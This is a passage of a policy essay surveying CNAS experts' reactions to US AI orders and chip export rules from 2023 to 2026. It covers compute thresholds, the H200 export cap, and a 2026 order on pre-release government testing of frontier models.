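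Scharre's trend may still have held for the very largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" allows for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more computing power. But if the order had survived with its reporting threshold unchanged, Anthropic could have released several leading models without having to report them. The drafters had tried to set the threshold high enough to exclude the models of 2023, and it turned out to be too high to cover many of those released in 2026. Commerce could have lowered it, but that would have drawn in more small developers and weaker models. backslashN thought the news was also bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need much less computing power than the monitors were looking for.

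AI companies have begun to discuss other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Better training methods can improve this score without more computation, so it would reflect some of the progress that a count of operations misses. It does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage in which, as Kaplan explains, models learn to write code and solve science problems.

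## 2024 to 2026: reactions to later AI orders and chip rules

No CNAS Responds installment on AI from after October 2023 has come to light. The series may have continued all the same. CNAS was still using the label in April 2024, and a page on a narrower event, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model in January 2025 or the December 2025 order on state AI laws, could easily have gone unnoticed. The quick comment on AI that did turn up appeared mostly as Noteworthy or CNAS Insights:

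| Date | Subject | Format | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum on AI | Noteworthy | 12 |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan | Noteworthy | 9 |
| 19 December 2025 | A Chinese chipmaking prototype | CNAS Insights | 3 |
| 16 January 2026 | H200 chip sales to China | CNAS Insights | 2 |
| 3 June 2026 | Trump's order on government review of frontier models | Noteworthy | 5 |
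| November 2026 | The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive | CNAS Insights | 2 |

CNAS also began publishing Noteworthy faster. The edition on the Biden AI order took three days, while the edition on the Action Plan came out the same day and the edition on the June 2026 order came out a day after President Trump signed it. The two later editions gave reporters an address for arranging interviews, as CNAS Responds does. A separate page of statements would have saved very little time, which may be why CNAS seems to have published fewer of them.

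### The October 2024 memorandum

The Biden AI order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a later memorandum. The memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting civil liberties, and to treat skilled immigration as a security priority. It also made the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the main contact for developers willing to have their models tested before release.

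Caleb Withers liked that the testing role was permanent. In the comments CNAS published, he contrasted the lasting capability set up by the memorandum with the many one-time reports the 2023 order had requested. He expected developers to be training models with at least 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed far less, so computation may have been the wrong thing to watch. Withers was more perceptive about what models could not yet do, writing that they struggled to stay on track over long tasks and that fixing this could transform autonomous hacking, among other fields. Hacking by AI was the main concern of the order Trump signed in June 2026.

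Scharre worried that the government was slow to use what American companies built. If the best US laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, he argued, and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector, the American lead was not worth much. He called the barriers to skilled immigration the country's "biggest own-goal" in the competition. Constanza Vidal Bustamante, a fellow in the technology program, understood why the administration wanted foreign talent quickly, but noted that the memorandum barely mentioned training Americans. She expected opposition from both parties.

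Janet Egan thought the chip controls could fail because slow permits and scarce electricity were already pushing data centers abroad, including to the Gulf, and because a spy who stole a model's weights would not need the computing power to train it. Geoffrey Gertz, who works in Kilcrease's program, was concerned about allies, because several countries had begun to suspect that Washington wanted to decide alone who could have advanced AI, and were trying to build their own.

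Vivek Chilukuri warned that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. Trump revoked the order that the memorandum came from on that day, but the memorandum remained in effect. He signed a replacement memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the replacement tells the security agencies to speed up their use of AI and removes some of the Biden restrictions.

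### 2025: the diffusion rule, the H20 and the AI Action Plan

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended controls on chips and model weights worldwide. Egan discussed it four days later on the podcast episode *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). The Trump administration began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

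In 2025 the administration twice changed its policy on the H20, the chip Nvidia had built to comply with the 2023 limits. In April it began to require a licence to sell the chip to China, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August an official said Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales, according to a news story in a round-up from CNAS (2025).

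Gertz made the clearest CNAS comment on the H20 reversal in the edition on the AI Action Plan, writing that many allies now wondered what the American strategy on chip controls was. The plan recommended loosening regulation, building data centers and power plants quickly, exporting American AI to friendly countries, and enforcing the chip controls more strictly. The administration argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set world standards, and that heavy regulation would smother the technology at an early stage.

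The nine authors liked much of the plan. Withers had been unsure whether the AI Safety Institute would survive the change of president. The administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and he was pleased that the plan gave it a central role in testing frontier models for security risks. He also supported using on-chip features to check where chips were. Gertz wanted a bigger budget for BIS. Egan and Chilukuri favoured selling complete packages of chips, models and applications. Chilukuri recalled that Huawei had often beaten Western companies to mobile network contracts by bundling equipment with financing and support.

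Most of their criticism was about other Trump policies that might undo the plan:

- Kilcrease thought that tariffs could raise new barriers to building data centers just as the plan removed old ones. She found it curious that the section on chip factories never mentioned tariffs, since the administration used them for so much else.
- Gertz wrote that trade disputes had made allies doubt whether the United States was a trusted partner.
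- Chilukuri objected to talk of "dominance" in a document that asked other countries to depend on American technology. He also noticed that the plan would steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, after Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on such laws. The amount at stake would grow, he predicted, as more government programs used AI.
- Ruby Scanlon, a research assistant, agreed with controlling the components of chipmaking machines, but only together with the other countries that make them. Otherwise foreign suppliers would take the sales, and American companies would have less to spend on research.

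Industry gave the same warning as Scanlon about the 2022 chip rules. A later CNAS comment on chipmaking tools put more weight on the risk of doing too little. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, which prints circuits on chips. Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Egan replied in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that the machine would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest. They were more concerned about the older machines China could still buy, which can also make advanced AI chips.

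### The H200 decision

In January 2026 the administration began to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20. On 13 January BIS issued a rule under which it could license exports of up to half the number sold in the United States, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the chip the next day.

The tariff works as an export fee. Each chip must pass through an American laboratory for testing on its way to China, so the government can tax it as an import. Egan and James Sanders suggest in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that this routing may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

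They estimated how many chips the cap would allow. Only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fell under both the rule and the tariff, so they counted those two, converting the AMD chip into H200s of equal computing power:

| | H200 | MI325X, in H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total sales | 2,000,000 | 97,000 |
| Sold for use in the US (85%) | 1,700,000 | about 82,000 |
| Cap for China (half) | 850,000 | about 41,000 |

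The total is about 890,000, or 2.3 million if BIS licensed every type of chip the rule covers. The starting figures are rough because Egan and Sanders inferred the H200's sales from those of a family of Nvidia chips and took the American share from data on AI computing power in general.

They compared the 890,000 with China's own production in 2026, which they put at 390,000 H200 equivalents, the average of two outside estimates. Their conversion puts those estimates at roughly 230,000 and 550,000, so the cap is between 1.6 and 3.9 times China's output for the year. The cap is a cumulative total, and American purchases of the H200 have nearly stopped growing, so China would get a large one-time addition rather than that many chips every year. Even so, 890,000 chips would provide close to all the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

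Egan and Sanders considered the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". An exporter must certify that no military user will get the chips, but a Chinese buyer can pass them on or rent them out over the internet. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen their customers, although Chinese law requires those companies to help the security services. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Egan and Sanders did not see how anyone could honestly certify this, because the H200 uses the same scarce factory capacity as Nvidia's newer chips and one of the main memory suppliers had sold out for the year.

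In an earlier commentary, *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Egan had rejected the usual argument for selling, that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them. Yet in July 2025 she had argued that exporting complete AI systems would give other countries less reason to build their own. The two positions are consistent if China means to make its own chips whatever it can buy, as Chilukuri had suggested in 2023. Beijing's behaviour partly supports this. Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter, while the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Egan and Sanders thought this kept up demand for Huawei's chips and left Beijing free to stop imports once it no longer needed them.

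It also means that 890,000 was the maximum number of sales, and a poor forecast of actual sales. Lawfare later described China as approving imports of the chips while also restricting them, as Congress considered a bill to take more control of export policy from the president.

Egan and Sanders conceded that the American lead would still widen if US computing power kept tripling every year and exports to China stayed fixed. They worried more about the precedent, because chipmakers would now ask to sell the next generation of chips too.

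### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Its opening section attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to stifle it with regulation, and proposes working with companies to handle the new security risks. In the comments CNAS published, Chilukuri accepted that a voluntary arrangement could work, but asked for how long. He thought it "untenable, to put it mildly" to let a few companies decide whether to cooperate before releasing the equivalent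 of cyber weapons. Withers thought the companies had less freedom than the text implied, since the Pentagon still listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and other developers would have noticed.

The Biden AI order required more of companies than the June order does, but the information it required was less useful. Developers had to report whatever red-team results they had, whereas the June order lets officials examine the model themselves if the developer agrees. Testing a model's capabilities also avoids the weakness of the Biden order's computing threshold.

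One problem with the new tests, Sanders pointed out, is that any threshold must either rise over time, to catch only the best models, or stay fixed and catch more and more of them. Keeping the tests secret lets officials choose, but outsiders then have to trust them to choose well. In 2024 Withers had supported adding classified testing to public testing, because governments have data on subjects such as nuclear weapons that outside evaluators lack. Sanders noted that researchers routinely publish their methods and results for cyber risks.

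Sanders also found two gaps. The order covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons, and it applies only to models a company plans to release. A developer could keep a model for its own research without showing it to anyone, and he thought the order might encourage this.

Daniel Remler, a senior fellow, questioned why the NSA should make the decisions when CAISI had the experience. Foreign customers might also hesitate to buy American models that an intelligence agency had handled. Nie doubted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could carry out its role. The order gave the agency 30 days to issue directives to protect civilian government systems, but it had lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and faced a proposed cut of $707 million. Nie also noted that an earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days' access, and that Trump reportedly withdrew that draft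 after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that it would slow the United States in its race with China.

### Autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump issued another AI order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), alongside an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. No CNAS reaction to the order is known. Scharre had published *The AGI Moment*, a full report on advanced AI, eight days before the order.

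Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November over an affair with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. CNAS experts Kilcrease and Chilukuri called the scandal a wake-up call for Congress in an Insights piece that was featured on the CNAS front page by 16 November. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that some members were already demanding investigations of Nvidia, new limits on chip exports and more oversight of the Commerce Department.

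The piece opens with the news that Huang has resigned. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that he returned after 11 days, and KKTV's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers he had not believed the woman was a spy. The case for Congress to act on chip exports never depended on who ran Nvidia, so his return does not weaken it.

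### Who still writes, and what they argue

Five of the eight people who responded to the Biden AI order the day it was issued also commented on the 2024 memorandum. Three of them commented on the Action Plan, and only one, Chilukuri, commented on the June 2026 order. Chilukuri and Withers are the only people to appear in all four Noteworthy editions on AI since November 2023. Some of the others, including Fist, Drexel and Depp, left CNAS. Scharre and Wallin were publishing longer reports in September 2026.

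The objections to the H200 rule resembled those in the October 2023 installment, where Krueger feared that officials would attach unenforceable conditions to licences and Kilcrease named cloud computing as the main gap. But CNAS experts had moved from judging whether new controls went far enough in 2023 to defending the principle of export controls by 2026, against an administration that wanted to sell chips.

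CNAS experts also took different positions on open models over time, though neither of the two quoted here necessarily changed his mind. In 2023 Scharre wanted to restrict the publication of the most advanced models' weights. By July 2025 Withers was writing that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in both capability and use, and that catching up should be the priority. Another Insights piece covered export controls that Beijing drafted in autumn 2026, which could affect open models.

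Howell's emphasis changed more clearly. In 2023 she wrote about the shortage of scientists and engineers and visas that might ease it. In 2025 she still wanted more engineers, but she endorsed the Trump administration's focus on teaching ordinary workers to use AI, and her comments did not mention visas.

### What each format can do

Readers can easily check an inline comment against the passage directly above it, and they can check CNAS's own introduction against the text too. The introduction to the June 2026 edition describes a plan to vet models 30 days before their public release, but the clause further down the page offers access for *up to* 30 days, before release to trusted partners, and only if the developer wishes. Sanders's point about models that never leave the company also comes from a close reading of that clause.

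The drawback is that nobody has to give an overall verdict. Gertz commented on five passages of the Action Plan, praising some and criticising others, and a reader cannot tell whether he thought the plan would do more good than harm. In the 2023 statements, experts usually made their overall view clear in a sentence or two. They could also raise issues that the document left out, as Fist did when he pointed to China's own chip subsidies.

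Neither format has room for a calculation like the one behind the 890,000 chips, which needed a table of assumptions and two appendices. In their essay, Egan and Sanders could also follow the H200 from the factory to a Chinese data center and show where each safeguard would fail, but they presented a single view. If Gertz had contributed a statement, he might have repeated his 2024 warning that overusing export controls drives other countries to build their own AI, and readers could have weighed it against Egan and Sanders's call to keep the controls strong.
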